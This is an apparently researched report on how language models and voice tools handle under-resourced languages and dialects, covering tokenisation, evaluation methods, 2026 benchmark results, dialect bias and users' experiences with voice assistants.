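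Comparing two scripts for one language avoids this problem. Bambara takes 2.4 tokens per word in the Latin alphabet and 10.9 in N'Ko, a script designed for it and related languages. Comparing tokenisers on the same text is also sound. For Amharic, GPT-5's tokeniser used 9.0 tokens per word, while the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 4, a model anyone can download, used 3.0. A large vocabulary helps only if it covers the language's script. Gemma 4's vocabulary is much larger than that of Alibaba's Qwen 3, but Qwen 3 needs about 30% fewer tokens for N'Ko.

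Developers can also add tokens to an existing vocabulary. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that this cut the average for eight Indian languages from 3.5 tokens per word to 2.2. Malayalam fell from 5.0 to 2.8, and Hindi from 2.1 to 1.7.

The disadvantage is much greater with some small or old models. According to *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026), the context window of TinyLlama, a small model, holds 1,528 words in the Latin alphabet but only 91 in Kannada script. *BHARATI* (2026) estimates that a 100-word answer in Tamil takes 890 steps with the tokeniser of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 205 with one designed for Indian languages. On a small test model, the Indian-language tokeniser cut the typical wait from 12.4 seconds to 2.9.

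It is less clear that cutting words into pieces makes the writing worse. Badhe and colleagues argue that it limits what a model can learn from each word. But Somide found almost no correlation between tokens per word and GPT-4o's accuracy on three tests in 15 African languages. Amharic had by far the most tokens per word, yet GPT-4o's accuracy was 59% in Amharic and 37% in Wolof, which had one of the lowest counts. Models also translate Maltese fairly well, although *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) puts it at about 3.1 tokens per word, tied with Greek for the highest of the languages it covers.

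These results suggest that the amount of training text matters more than the tokeniser, though the tokeniser may still have an effect. Only one of the 15 languages, Amharic, had a very high token count, and the tests measured answers to questions, not writing. Somide also concludes that developers can switch to a cheaper tokeniser without a predictable loss of accuracy. The data cannot support this, because all the accuracy figures come from one model. A tokeniser is built into its model, so switching means using a different model, which may be better or worse at the language.

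### Further training, mostly in English

Burkert and colleagues list ten languages, including English, Japanese, Polish and Arabic, in which every major laboratory gives its models dedicated training after pre-training. A Guarani reader can tell a natural answer from a stiff, word-for-word translation. But if hardly any of the human judgements used in this later training are about Guarani, the model trained to predict those judgements has little data from which to learn to score the natural answer higher, so training does not push the language model towards natural Guarani.

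The model may still learn to be helpful in Guarani from examples in English, but this seems to work only partly. Badhe and colleagues cite research by Shen and colleagues in which models were more likely to write harmful text and stray from what the user had asked in low-resource languages. Developers try to correct both problems after pre-training. But the models were also pre-trained on less text in those languages, so the finding does not show how much of the problem comes from the later training.

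### What carries over from one language to another

Transfer works well for reasoning. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models, most of them from Google, where the team works. They put each question to a model ten times in its original language and ten times in each of the other languages. They then looked for the number $m$ that best predicts success in the other languages from success in the original:

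$$\hat{m} = \arg\min_m \sum_i (t_i - m s_i)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of correct answers to question $i$ in the original language, and $t_i$ is the average share in the other languages. If $m$ is 1, the model answers equally reliably in every language. If $m$ is 0.5 and the model always gets a question right in the original language, it gets that question right half the time in the others.

The median on school mathematics was 0.90 for older models and 0.97 for newer ones. On multiple-choice questions that require reasoning about concepts, it rose from 0.75 to 0.93. Bajpai and colleagues call both tests nearly solved, though they acknowledge that the newer models' training data may have included the questions. The mathematics test covers only ten languages besides English, most of which have plenty of text.

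Facts carry over less well. A third test uses questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and newer models showed no clear improvement on it. The average score was 0.79 when the question and article were in the same script and 0.62 when the scripts differed. Script made little difference on the other two tests. A name that looks quite different in another alphabet may be harder for a model to connect with the facts in its training data.

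Models often cannot rely on English for another language's grammar, because English has no equivalent rule. Fijian uses "kana" for eating in general and "kania" for eating something in particular. In Khmer, a number needs a counting word that suits the object, such as one for animals and another for sets of clothes. When Burkert and colleagues gave five models a Fijian sentence and a Khmer sentence that broke these rules, three models accepted the Fijian sentence and four accepted the Khmer one.

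An otherwise correct answer can also lack local knowledge. In Massey University's *AI speaks English* (2026), the computer scientist Surangika Ranathunga describes a generated mathematics problem in which someone travels from Britain to Sri Lanka with a gift of Ceylon tea. The arithmetic works, but the traveller is taking the tea to the country it comes from.

### How researchers judge the writing

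Many tests of multilingual ability are translated English exams. A model may read a question in Swahili and pick an answer without having to write a sentence of Swahili, so a high score is evidence of reading and reasoning, not of good writing. The questions also tend to cover what English speakers thought worth asking. Mistakes in translation can make a model look worse than it is, so Bajpai and colleagues used a corrected version of the mathematics test.

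Older results show that models can understand a language much better than they write it. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. In the same analysis, the models did markedly worse at translating into African languages than at tasks that required only understanding.

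Researchers often score translations by counting how many words or short strings of letters they share with a human translation. Suppose the human version is "The clinic does not open on Sunday". The output "The clinic does open on Sunday" reverses the meaning, although all six of its words are in the human version. "The clinic is closed on Sundays" is correct but shares only three of its six words with the human version. Such scores can separate very bad translations from decent ones, but they are unreliable for comparing good ones, and they require a human translation.

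Native speakers are the best source of evidence on writing because they can judge whether a text sounds natural. But they are slow, expensive and sometimes hard to find, and they disagree with each other. For Burkert and colleagues' grammar test, three professional linguists per language wrote sentences and checked each other's work. They rejected about one in six sentences, even though the team had chosen only languages with a settled standard. In a language with competing spellings or several strong dialects, raters may disagree about what good writing is.

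Many researchers therefore use another model to do the rating. This is risky for under-resourced languages, because a model that writes a language badly may also miss another model's mistakes in it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mention the method, but only 33 focused on these languages. Those 33 often used a single model as judge and trusted its ratings too readily. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends checking both the judge and its instructions separately for each language.

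When a text is translated from English into another language and back, the judge can compare the two English texts without having to read the other language. To check this method, Burkert and colleagues asked three professional linguists to score 300 results. The average human and average model scores correlated at 0.78, and agreement was about as good for under-resourced languages as for the rest.

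But neither the models nor the linguists saw the intermediate translation. A model could leave the tone marks out of its Yoruba, or put English words in its Fijian, and still recover the meaning when translating back. A poor score is also ambiguous, because the model may have translated well and then misread the result. The method measures how much meaning survives, which is necessary for good writing but not enough.

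### Results from 2026

The gap has nearly closed for school mathematics and multiple-choice reasoning in the languages researchers test most. It has narrowed for translation but remains large for the smallest languages. Burkert and colleagues found that the average score for under-resourced languages rose from 0.33 for the earliest models to 0.51 for the latest, while the average for well-resourced languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap therefore fell from 0.49 to 0.34.

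The best recent models did much better than these averages, scoring about 0.74 for under-resourced languages. On the judges' scale, this is a rise from roughly 2.3, where much of the meaning was missing, to 4.0, where most of it was preserved. The starting point is uncertain because the test includes few models from before 2025. Well-resourced languages also had little room to improve, so the gap was likely to narrow somewhat. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, averaging 0.82 across all 29 languages.

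OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes translated tests for five African languages. In one set of results, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 80% of questions correctly in English and 6% in Amharic. The newer GPT-4o mini scored 94% and 43%, narrowing the gap from 74 points to 51. These tests, too, measured whether answers were correct, not how well the models wrote.

Even strong models still show a gap between English and other languages on longer tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents on multi-step tasks in English and ten other languages. It counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The table gives the difference between English and the average of the other languages.

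| Agent | Gap to English |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 points |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 18.4 points |

Of the three leading agents, Gemini had the smallest gap between English and the other languages but the lowest scores in both. Claude solved about 74% of the tasks in the other languages, so it would be the better choice for most of their speakers despite its slightly larger gap. Faults in the translated tasks may account for some of these gaps.

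Grammar is harder to assess. Burkert and colleagues asked models whether each of 100 sentences per language contained an error, which half of them did. They scored the answers on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, were right about 68% of the time, and Gemini scored 0.36. More than half of the 53 models did no better than chance. The models were more likely to accept a wrong sentence than to reject a correct one.

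These scores make the models look worse than they are in ordinary use, because the linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five other models had misjudged. On errors not selected for difficulty, Gemini scored 0.94 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90. The test measures how well a model notices errors, so it is good evidence against relying on one as the only proofreader but weak evidence about how often it writes ungrammatical sentences. Each language also has its own set of sentences, so the scores can't be compared to find the languages in which the models' grammar is worst.

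A model's own list of the languages it supports is a poor guide to its abilities. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 left Akan off its list but correctly translated the sentence about Nin's first day of school into English. GPT-5.4 did much the same with Balinese. These translations into English show that the models could read the languages, but not whether they could write them.

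Newer models may have narrowed the gap further. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes plans to test GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two closely related Namibian languages that larger benchmarks tend to leave out.

### Machine-translated text in the training data

Machine translation can make a language seem to have more usable text than it does. A company may publish its website in dozens of languages without asking speakers to check the translations, or a volunteer may use a translation tool to fill a small Wikipedia. Developers then collect these pages as training data. A model trained on them learns the translation tool's mistakes, and if the next volunteer uses that model, the mistakes spread to more articles.

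Machine-translation errors affect small languages more because there is less human writing to dilute them. If a volunteer adds 4,000 machine-translated articles to a Wikipedia that has 1,000 human-written ones of similar length, four fifths of its text is then machine-translated. The same 4,000 articles would hardly change the English Wikipedia, and other editors would probably notice the mistakes. Translated text can still teach a model vocabulary and facts, but it tends to follow the phrasing of the original, so it is a poor source of idiom.

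Each step in this loop is plausible, but the evidence that it makes models write worse is indirect. Burkert and colleagues think models accept some ungrammatical sentences because native speakers often make the same mistakes in the text that models learn from. If that is right, models could pick up a translation tool's mistakes in the same way. A direct test would be to measure how much of a language's training text is machine-translated, then train the same model with and without that text.

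In a small experiment reported in *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) added artificial sentences to the training data of a program that labels words in Hausa and Fongbe. Adding about 500 Fongbe sentences written and labelled by Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the program's score for finding names and dates from 84.2% to 82.4%. Adding a similar number raised its accuracy at identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from 85.4% to 85.8%. Adding sentences that a translation system had turned into English and back changed the results on both tasks by less than half a point.

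The drop for names and dates probably came more from wrong labels than from bad Fongbe, since a program can learn the wrong boundaries of a name from a mislabeled sentence even when the Fongbe is good. Adjovi and colleagues also trained only the final part of the program, which assigns the labels, and left the underlying language model unchanged. Their experiment therefore shows that artificial data can do harm, but it could not show whether artificial text damages a model's knowledge of the language.

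## Can a model that understands a dialect also write it?

A language model's ability to understand a question written in a dialect does not guarantee that it can answer as well as it would answer the standard version, or that it can write the dialect. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, July 2026), an experiment on dialect training, gives the example of a customer from the north of England who writes "Me parcel's not arrived". A current model will understand the message but reply in standard American English. A model may not even understand a message written in a smaller dialect.

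### Which stage of training matters?

Painter and colleagues tested which stages of training affect how well a model understands a dialect and which affect how well it writes one. They used three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google that anyone can download. First they continued each model's pre-training on about 20 million tokens of English from 18 varieties, including those of Nigeria, Jamaica and Hong Kong. Next they fine-tuned each model on good answers to users' requests. For part of the experiment, a program rewrote these answers with grammar from Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Finally they tried three methods of alignment, the stage that pushes a model towards preferred answers.

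The researchers conclude that pre-training and fine-tuning determine a model's test scores, while alignment changes its writing in ways the tests don't measure. Alibaba's model is the clearest case of a model getting better at understanding dialect without getting better at writing it. Its score for telling positive from negative texts in British, Indian and Australian English rose from 86.1% to 89.9% after the extra pre-training and barely changed in later stages. After that pre-training, the models' writing still had almost no dialect features. But Meta's model hardly improved at understanding after the extra pre-training, and Google's got worse. The writing test also used questions such as "What's your take on people who are always late?", which don't particularly invite a reply in dialect.

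The models began to use dialect features when the team fine-tuned them on the rewritten answers. Two speakers of each variety compared 25 pairs of answers from Meta's model. Excluding ties, they judged the fine-tuned version more dialectal than the ordinary version 87% of the time for Northern British English, 84% for Indian English and 48% for Australian English. They had no consistent preference between the fine-tuned version and one that had also gone through alignment. Fine-tuning therefore seems to matter more for writing dialect than the paper's conclusion implies.

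Alignment also changed some test scores. On a set of reasoning problems, one method lowered the score of Meta's model from 45.6% to 30.7%, and another raised the score of Alibaba's model from 53.7% to 74.2%.

Two of the alignment methods needed an automatic score for how dialectal an answer was. The team trained a classifier to detect grammatical features listed in a linguistic atlas, and calculated:

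$$\mathrm{score} = \log\left(1 + \sum_{i \in F} p_i\right)$$

Here $F$ is the set of features for the target variety (38 for Indian English), and $p_i$ is the classifier's estimated probability that the answer contains feature $i$. The score rises with the number of different features, whether or not a speaker would use them together. A smaller part of the reward was for keeping the original answer's meaning.

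Judges who compared the three methods found that GRPO, the one that raised this score the most, produced the least dialectal answers. In a separate count, its answers also had the fewest visible dialect features in Meta's and Alibaba's models. The model had probably learned what the classifier responds to, which differs from what speakers recognise. The exact ranking of the methods is uncertain because each variety had only two annotators, who often disagreed.

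### Two German dialects

Bigger gaps appear in dialects with less written text than the varieties in *DiaLLM*. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) digitised a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. They gave 12 downloadable models the meaning of a word, such as "hunger", and asked for the dialect word, in this case "Schimmes". They also gave the models the dialect word and asked for its meaning, and repeated both tests with an English dictionary.

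| Task | Mainz dialect | English |
|---|---|---|
| Write the word from its definition | 0.56% | 58.77% |
| Define the word | 4.24% | 86.89% |

The first row somewhat understates the models' ability, because an answer counted only if it matched the dictionary's spelling. The dialect has no fixed spelling, and even its name can be written "Meenzerisch" or "Määnzerisch". Spelling cannot explain the results in the second row, where another model judged whether two definitions meant the same thing. The models could not define most of the words. Some of these words may be rare even in Mainz, since the dialect has been losing its distinctive vocabulary for decades. A sentence around each word would also have made it easier to guess.

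Bui and colleagues also gave one model a list of rules for converting between the dialect and Standard German. Its accuracy at defining dialect words rose from 6.3% to 8.4%, but its accuracy at writing them did not improve. Rules about sounds can help a model recognize "Kuldur" as "Kultur", the German for "culture", but the model cannot use them to derive "Schimmes", the dialect word for hunger.

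Bavarian has more speakers and its own Wikipedia, and models can write some of it. Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026), in *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, tried nine models and chose GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the best at Bavarian. They had it write 1,500 question-answer pairs. A native speaker checked 100 of them and found that 70% of the questions were in Standard German, but only 6% of the answers were.

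The model wrote the questions in standard German but used at least some dialect in the answers, even though it wrote each question and its answer in the same response. Winkler and colleagues suggest this is because questions are rare in the model's training text, and questions in Bavarian are rarer still. Even the answers often contained only one dialect word or gave a noun the wrong gender.

The team then asked 76 dialect speakers to rate nine of the model's answers and one sentence translated by a person. On a scale from 0 to 3, the model's answers averaged 1.1 for how dialectal they were, and the human sentence scored 2.5. The difference was smaller when speakers rated whether they would say the sentence themselves, with 1.4 for the model's answers and 1.8 for the human sentence. Bavarian varies from place to place, so a speaker from one region may reject a good sentence from another.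 One human sentence is also too few for a reliable comparison.

### Why models drift towards the standard

One reason for the drift is that most training text is in the standard variety. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) connects this to how schools and publishers spread one standard form of each language, which produced the large, fairly uniform body of text that language models need. About 300,000 people in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, speak German dialects in everyday life and write them in informal messages, but these dialects are largely absent from training data. They also have no agreed spelling, so a tokenizer may split the same word in several different ways.

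Models can drift toward the standard variety even when the user has written in dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six downloadable models on tweets in AAE. All six gave standard continuations a higher probability on average. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". The difference was largest for tweets with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

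Part of this preference may come from who wrote the continuations rather than from dialect. The AAE continuations came from real tweets, while another language model wrote the standard ones, and models tend to predict machine-written text more easily. The models also responded to the dialect more than these averages suggest. When Microsoft's Phi-4 had to choose between two continuations, it picked the AAE one 39% of the time after AAE text and 11% of the time after standard text. Google's Gemma 3 chose AAE after AAE text 63% of the time in one part of the study and 43% in another, so it is unclear whether it is an exception.

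Alignment can add to the drift through the reward model, a second model that scores the language model's answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in AAE and often favoured the standard version. A language model trained to score well with such a reward model would learn to avoid the dialect. No study has measured how much of the drift comes from alignment and how much from the shortage of dialect text.

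### Answering dialect questions equally well

A model that replies in the standard language can still be useful if it understands the question. In *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026) translated 400 questions from standard Bengali into nine regional dialects, had native speakers correct the translations, and asked 19 downloadable models to answer every version in standard Bengali. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each answer with the answer to the standard version of the question and scored it out of 10, mostly for understanding, accuracy and completeness. People checked the lowest-confidence scores.

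The models did best on the dialect of Tangail, which is close to the standard, and worst on that of Chittagong.

| Model | Tangail | Chittagong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8.99 | 8.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.22 | 7.80 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.59 | 5.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.76 | 3.25 |
| Average of all 19 | 7.68 | 5.44 |

Chittagonian is different enough from standard Bengali that Occhini and colleagues counted it as a separate language. The better models understood much of it, but larger models did not always do better, as OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models show. An answer mostly in a script other than Bengali lost all its points. The instruction to answer in standard Bengali was itself in dialect, so a model that misread it could have lost many points even if it understood the question. The scores can also hide poor answers, because a model that was equally wrong in the dialect and in standard Bengali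 lost no points.

People who write English as a second language face a related problem. Learner English is not a dialect, because a learner's mistakes depend on their first language and change as they improve. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied the effect of such writing with FABLE, a collection of 190,911 English prompts. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English, varying the skill level separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and spelling and punctuation.

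They tested 34 downloadable models on 5,000 of these prompts. Each additional point on the four-point scale for a skill was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of one skill would therefore correspond to an improvement of at most about 0.4 points. That is modest, but a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of only 0.21 points.

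The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they tended to match a prompt's weak organisation or limited vocabulary, which is unhelpful for someone who wants a well-written email. Some of the loss in quality may come from missing information. The instructions for the lowest content level asked for vague or off-topic ideas, and no model can answer a request that leaves out what the user wants. Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings and found that better grammar was not associated with better answers. The prompts were machine-made imitations of learners' English, so real learners may have different problems.

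### How models judge people who write in dialect

A model can understand a dialect and still associate its speakers with negative traits. Sociolinguists have long studied such associations in people by playing them recordings in different dialects and asking them to rate the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models tweets in AAE and in standard American English and compared the traits the models linked to the writers. The models linked writers of the AAE tweets to more negative traits, such as "dirty" and "lazy".

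When the researchers named the writer's race, the models were more positive about African Americans. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that the contrast was strongest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The training had apparently taught them not to express prejudice when race was mentioned, but had not removed the negative associations with the dialect.

Those models are now several generations old. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They measured the difference with Cohen's $d$:

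$$d = \frac{\bar{x}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average difference between the ratings of the standard and AAE versions, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. When the models rated each tweet separately, $d$ for articulateness ranged from 0.59 to 0.69. If the differences followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.6 would mean the standard version scored higher in about 73% of pairs. Most of the other differences were smaller, but nearly all favoured the standard version.

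The differences grew when a model rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, $d$ rose by 52% on average. A test that presents one text at a time could therefore miss much of the bias in uses where a model compares people, such as ranking job applicants.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. They say this made the bias worse, contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings, but their own results are more mixed. Naming the dialect increased the differences for two models when they rated tweets side by side, but reduced them for two models when they rated tweets separately. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Hofmann and colleagues named the writer's race, not the dialect.

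Comparing the tweets may exaggerate the effect of dialect. Paid workers wrote the standard versions of real AAE tweets, and they may have also tidied up typing mistakes and slang. A model might then rate the original as less articulate partly because it was more casual. Comparing AAE tweets with equally casual tweets in standard English would help separate the effect of dialect from the effect of casual writing.

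Dialect can also change how a model classifies a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* asked models to label AAE posts and their standard English translations as positive, negative or neutral. To check that translation had not changed the meaning, it translated the standard version back into AAE and counted only posts whose two AAE versions got the same label. The standard version got a different label for 13% of these posts with Gemma 3 and 48% with Llama 3.1 70B. Llama often gave different labels even to two AAE versions of a post, so some of the 48% is probably general inconsistency.

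### Accents in synthetic speech

A synthetic voice can read dialect text in the wrong accent even when the text is right. People in Mainz pronounce the "ch" in "ich", the German for "I", like "sch". A voice trained only on speakers of Standard German would use the standard sound, and would probably do the same in every dialect word with these letters. Synthetic voices learn how letters sound from recordings paired with text, and a dialect with few recordings and no settled spelling gives them little to learn from.

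There is much less evidence on accents than on written dialect. Painter and colleagues tested only text. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), a larger project on nine national varieties of English, also tested only text and leaves accents to future work.

The way developers test voices could also discourage regional accents. They often run a speech recogniser on the synthetic speech and count its errors. Recognisers make more errors on many dialects, so a voice with an accurate regional accent could score worse than one with a standard accent. Listeners from the region would be better judges, especially if they rated the accent separately from how easy the voice was to understand.

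### Should a model reply in the user's dialect?

If someone asks a model to shorten a message and it also replaces their AAE with standard English, it has made a change they did not ask for. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research by Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. Keeping the user's dialect when editing their text is easy to defend, but whether a model should use that dialect in its own replies is more controversial.

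Painter and colleagues argue that speakers should have the option of a reply in their own variety, even if not everyone wants one. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a survey of 104 Black Americans, who wanted to decide when a model uses AAE. They tended to prefer mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAE in informal ones. In a separate exercise, 228 Black Americans rated AAE from models given suitable instructions and examples as about as authentic as transcripts of real speech. Models may therefore often be able to write AAE when a user asks for it.

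Oh and colleagues are more cautious about how much dialect a model should use. They asked linguists to mark which features in a standard list of dialect grammar a model should reproduce. The linguists ruled out up to 90% of the features, depending on the variety. For instance, they agreed that people often say "like" as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but that a model should not.

Native speakers of six varieties then compared replies that used only the approved features with replies that imitated users more fully. They preferred the restrained version 81% of the time and the fuller one 4% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Speakers of Irish English were nearly unanimous, while speakers of Indian English preferred the restrained version only 53% of the time. But both replies contained dialect, so the test cannot show whether speakers would have preferred standard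 American English to either.

The preference for restraint is understandable, because models easily exaggerate a dialect. An earlier system that Oh and colleagues tested put "thou" into Irish English, and Irish annotators called the word archaic. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers judged 35% of one model's ordinary continuations of AAE text to be exaggerated. The figure fell to 5% after the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it follow the dialect more closely, so following a dialect more closely does not have to mean exaggerating it more. The three judges belonged to the research team, though they did not know which texts came from the adjusted model.

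A model that chooses which dialect to write in also has to identify the user's dialect correctly. Oh and colleagues found that even the best of 17 models named the right variety only about 70% of the time, and none reached 40% for Canadian English. A shopping assistant that mistakes a British customer for an American could offer trousers when the customer asks for "red pants" and wants underwear. Fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy from about 30% to 90% on short conversations that resembled its training examples, but only from 39% to 58% on real texts from six countries.

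Platzgummer and colleagues argue that whether models should handle non-standard varieties is mainly a political question, and that companies should not decide it for speakers based on commercial interests. A setting that lets users choose which variety a model uses would give speakers more control, and the model would not have to infer their preference. However, the setting would be of little use to someone from Mainz until a model learns the local dialect's vocabulary.

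## What do repeated failures do to the people who use voice tools?

People who are often misunderstood by voice tools repeat themselves, change how they speak and get frustrated, and some go back to typing. Most of the evidence comes from users' own accounts, usually without a comparison group. These accounts are good evidence of what people go through, but they seldom show how much more trouble these people have than other users.

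### A survey of four communities

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Between July 2023 and August 2025, the research team questioned speakers of under-represented varieties of English at four sites in the southern United States, in person or online. The team recruited 494 people and kept the 215 who belonged to the communities it was studying and had answered nearly all the questions. All 215 said they regularly used voice technology.

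| Site | People | Main communities | Where the team found them | Background ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | Black | Community centres, a conference of Black engineers | 44.2% |
| Gulf Coast | 61 | Black, French Creole | Word of mouth | 52.5% |
| Miami Beach | 43 | Caribbean Hispanic, Black | Students and staff of one university | 62.8% |
| Tucson | 25 | Native American | A Yaqui cultural centre, a university's Native American student centre | 72.0% |

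The last column gives the share who agreed that voice technologies don't seem to take their cultural, ethnic or racial background into account, which was 53.5% overall. Liang and Wassink call this exclusion, a stronger word than the statement people agreed with. 51.2% also said that assistants took their words out of context, 36.7% that speaking clearly enough took too much physical effort, and 27.4% that they felt self-conscious about their speech.

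Atlanta had the lowest share for all four statements, possibly because people there answered an earlier version of the questionnaire with five extra statements. One was that voice technologies forced them to change the way they talk, and someone who ticked it may have seen no need to tick the more general statement about their background. Tucson had the highest share for all four, but only 25 people took part there.

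None of the sites used a random sample, and people who have had trouble with voice tools have more reason to answer questions about them. The participants were also fairly young, with an average age between 23 and 34 at each site. The percentages therefore describe these 215 people and are not estimates for all Black or Native American users.

### Repeating, slowing down and style-shifting

Liang and Wassink also asked what people did when a voice tool failed to understand them. Participants could choose as many answers as they liked.

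| Response | Share | Sites offering this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat what they said | 82.8% | All four |
| Speak louder | 72.9% | All except Atlanta |
| Slow down | 71.3% | All except Atlanta |
| Do the task by hand | 69.0% | All except Atlanta |
| Enunciate more | 66.7% | All except Atlanta |
| Change the words | 59.7% | All except Atlanta |
| Stop using the technology | 49.8% | All four |
| Imitate the assistant | 26.5% | All four |
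| Ask someone else to do it | 21.9% | All four |

Word error rate (WER) does not capture the work users do to get past repeated failures. If an assistant sets a timer only on the third attempt, WER counts the wrong words in the first two, but not the time the user lost or the effort of working out what to change. Liang and Wassink take this point partly from Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), who studied how poorly performing language technology affects speakers of African American English (AAE).

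Speakers of the standard variety also repeat themselves and raise their voices at machines. Liang and Wassink did not survey any of these speakers, so the table can't show how much of this extra work is due to dialect. They also did not test how well a recogniser understood the participants, so it is unknown whether the people with the highest error rates did the most extra work.

Style-shifting, which many people call code-switching, means changing from one variety to another to suit the listener or, here, the machine. In Atlanta, 58.1% of participants said they did this or otherwise changed the way they spoke. One person on the Gulf Coast said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it."

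*Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024) describes similar experiences among 16 multicultural people in Pittsburgh, all of whom had previously had trouble with voice assistants. One woman had to mispronounce her relatives' names to get her assistant to call them. One man could not add an Indian spice to his online shopping by either its English or its Hindi name, and he wondered whether he needed accent training.

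Recordings also show that people change their speech when they imagine talking to a voice assistant. In *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, Cohn, Mengesha and colleagues (2024) had 19 Black adults ask the same questions as if speaking to a voice assistant, someone they knew and a stranger. The participants spoke more slowly and varied their pitch less when addressing the assistant. These changes did not depend on how often they said recognisers misheard them.

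According to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024), Cohn thinks people have a set way of talking to technology that they use to be better understood. That would explain why the changes in speech were unrelated to reported errors. But all 19 participants had experienced problems with voice technology, so the experiment could not compare them with people who had not. Slow, flat speech can still be AAE, and the measurements do not show whether participants dropped features of the dialect.

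Switching dialects may take mental effort even when it works. Liang and Wassink cite research, including experiments with Swiss German speakers, suggesting that people who use two dialects have to suppress one to speak the other. A participant in Tucson reported thinking much more about how they were talking when using voice tools than in daily life.

Liang and Wassink also count managing one's feelings as work. A Miami Beach participant, for example, described having to tell themselves to relax because the system was still learning.

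### Why people blame themselves

Many participants said voice technology was not made for people like them, yet felt that its mistakes were their fault. One person in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." A Navajo speaker in Tucson said voice tools were not made with Native people in mind, but also described always asking what they themselves were doing wrong.

The two reactions that Liang and Wassink call a paradox may come at different times. The Navajo speaker said that when a command failed, it never occurred to them that the technology might be at fault. They may have blamed themselves then and recognised the system's limits only later, perhaps when a researcher asked. If so, knowing about bias in speech recognition would do little to stop people from blaming themselves.

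It is also unclear how common self-blame is. Liang and Wassink say that Gulf Coast participants expressed the most, but they give no count for any site, and their clearest examples come from Tucson and Atlanta.

For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) had 30 African Americans keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. When asked what caused the errors, most participants blamed the technology, for instance because its designers had not prepared it for accents or slang, while five (17%) pointed to the way they had spoken. The researchers write in their discussion that participants attributed errors to their race rather than to the system, which does not match these answers.

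In the same study, 93% said they had changed the way they spoke to get better results, and 77% felt frustrated when errors occurred. Having to change their speech bothered 67% of them. These figures are probably higher than they would be among Black users in general, because Mengesha and colleagues chose only people who had experienced errors and already believed their way of speaking was the cause. Even this group was divided on whether they had to change their speech because the technology does not understand people of their racial group. Of the 28 who answered, 15 agreed and nine disagreed.

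Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problems in the diaries may be just as common among other users. For example, one participant's phone called the wrong person.

Other people can also blame the speaker. One man told Wenzel and Kaufman about his grandmother, who used Siri to make phone calls because she found the iPhone's screen difficult. Her calls kept reaching the wrong relatives, sometimes in the middle of the night. The family assumed the technology worked and pressed her to say the commands properly. When they visited, they found she had been saying them correctly. They replaced the iPhone with a flip phone and taught her to use speed dial.

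### Do the same errors affect people differently?

Black users might report more distress because recognisers make more errors on their speech, because each error affects them more, or both. In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) exposed Black and white users to identical errors to separate these explanations.

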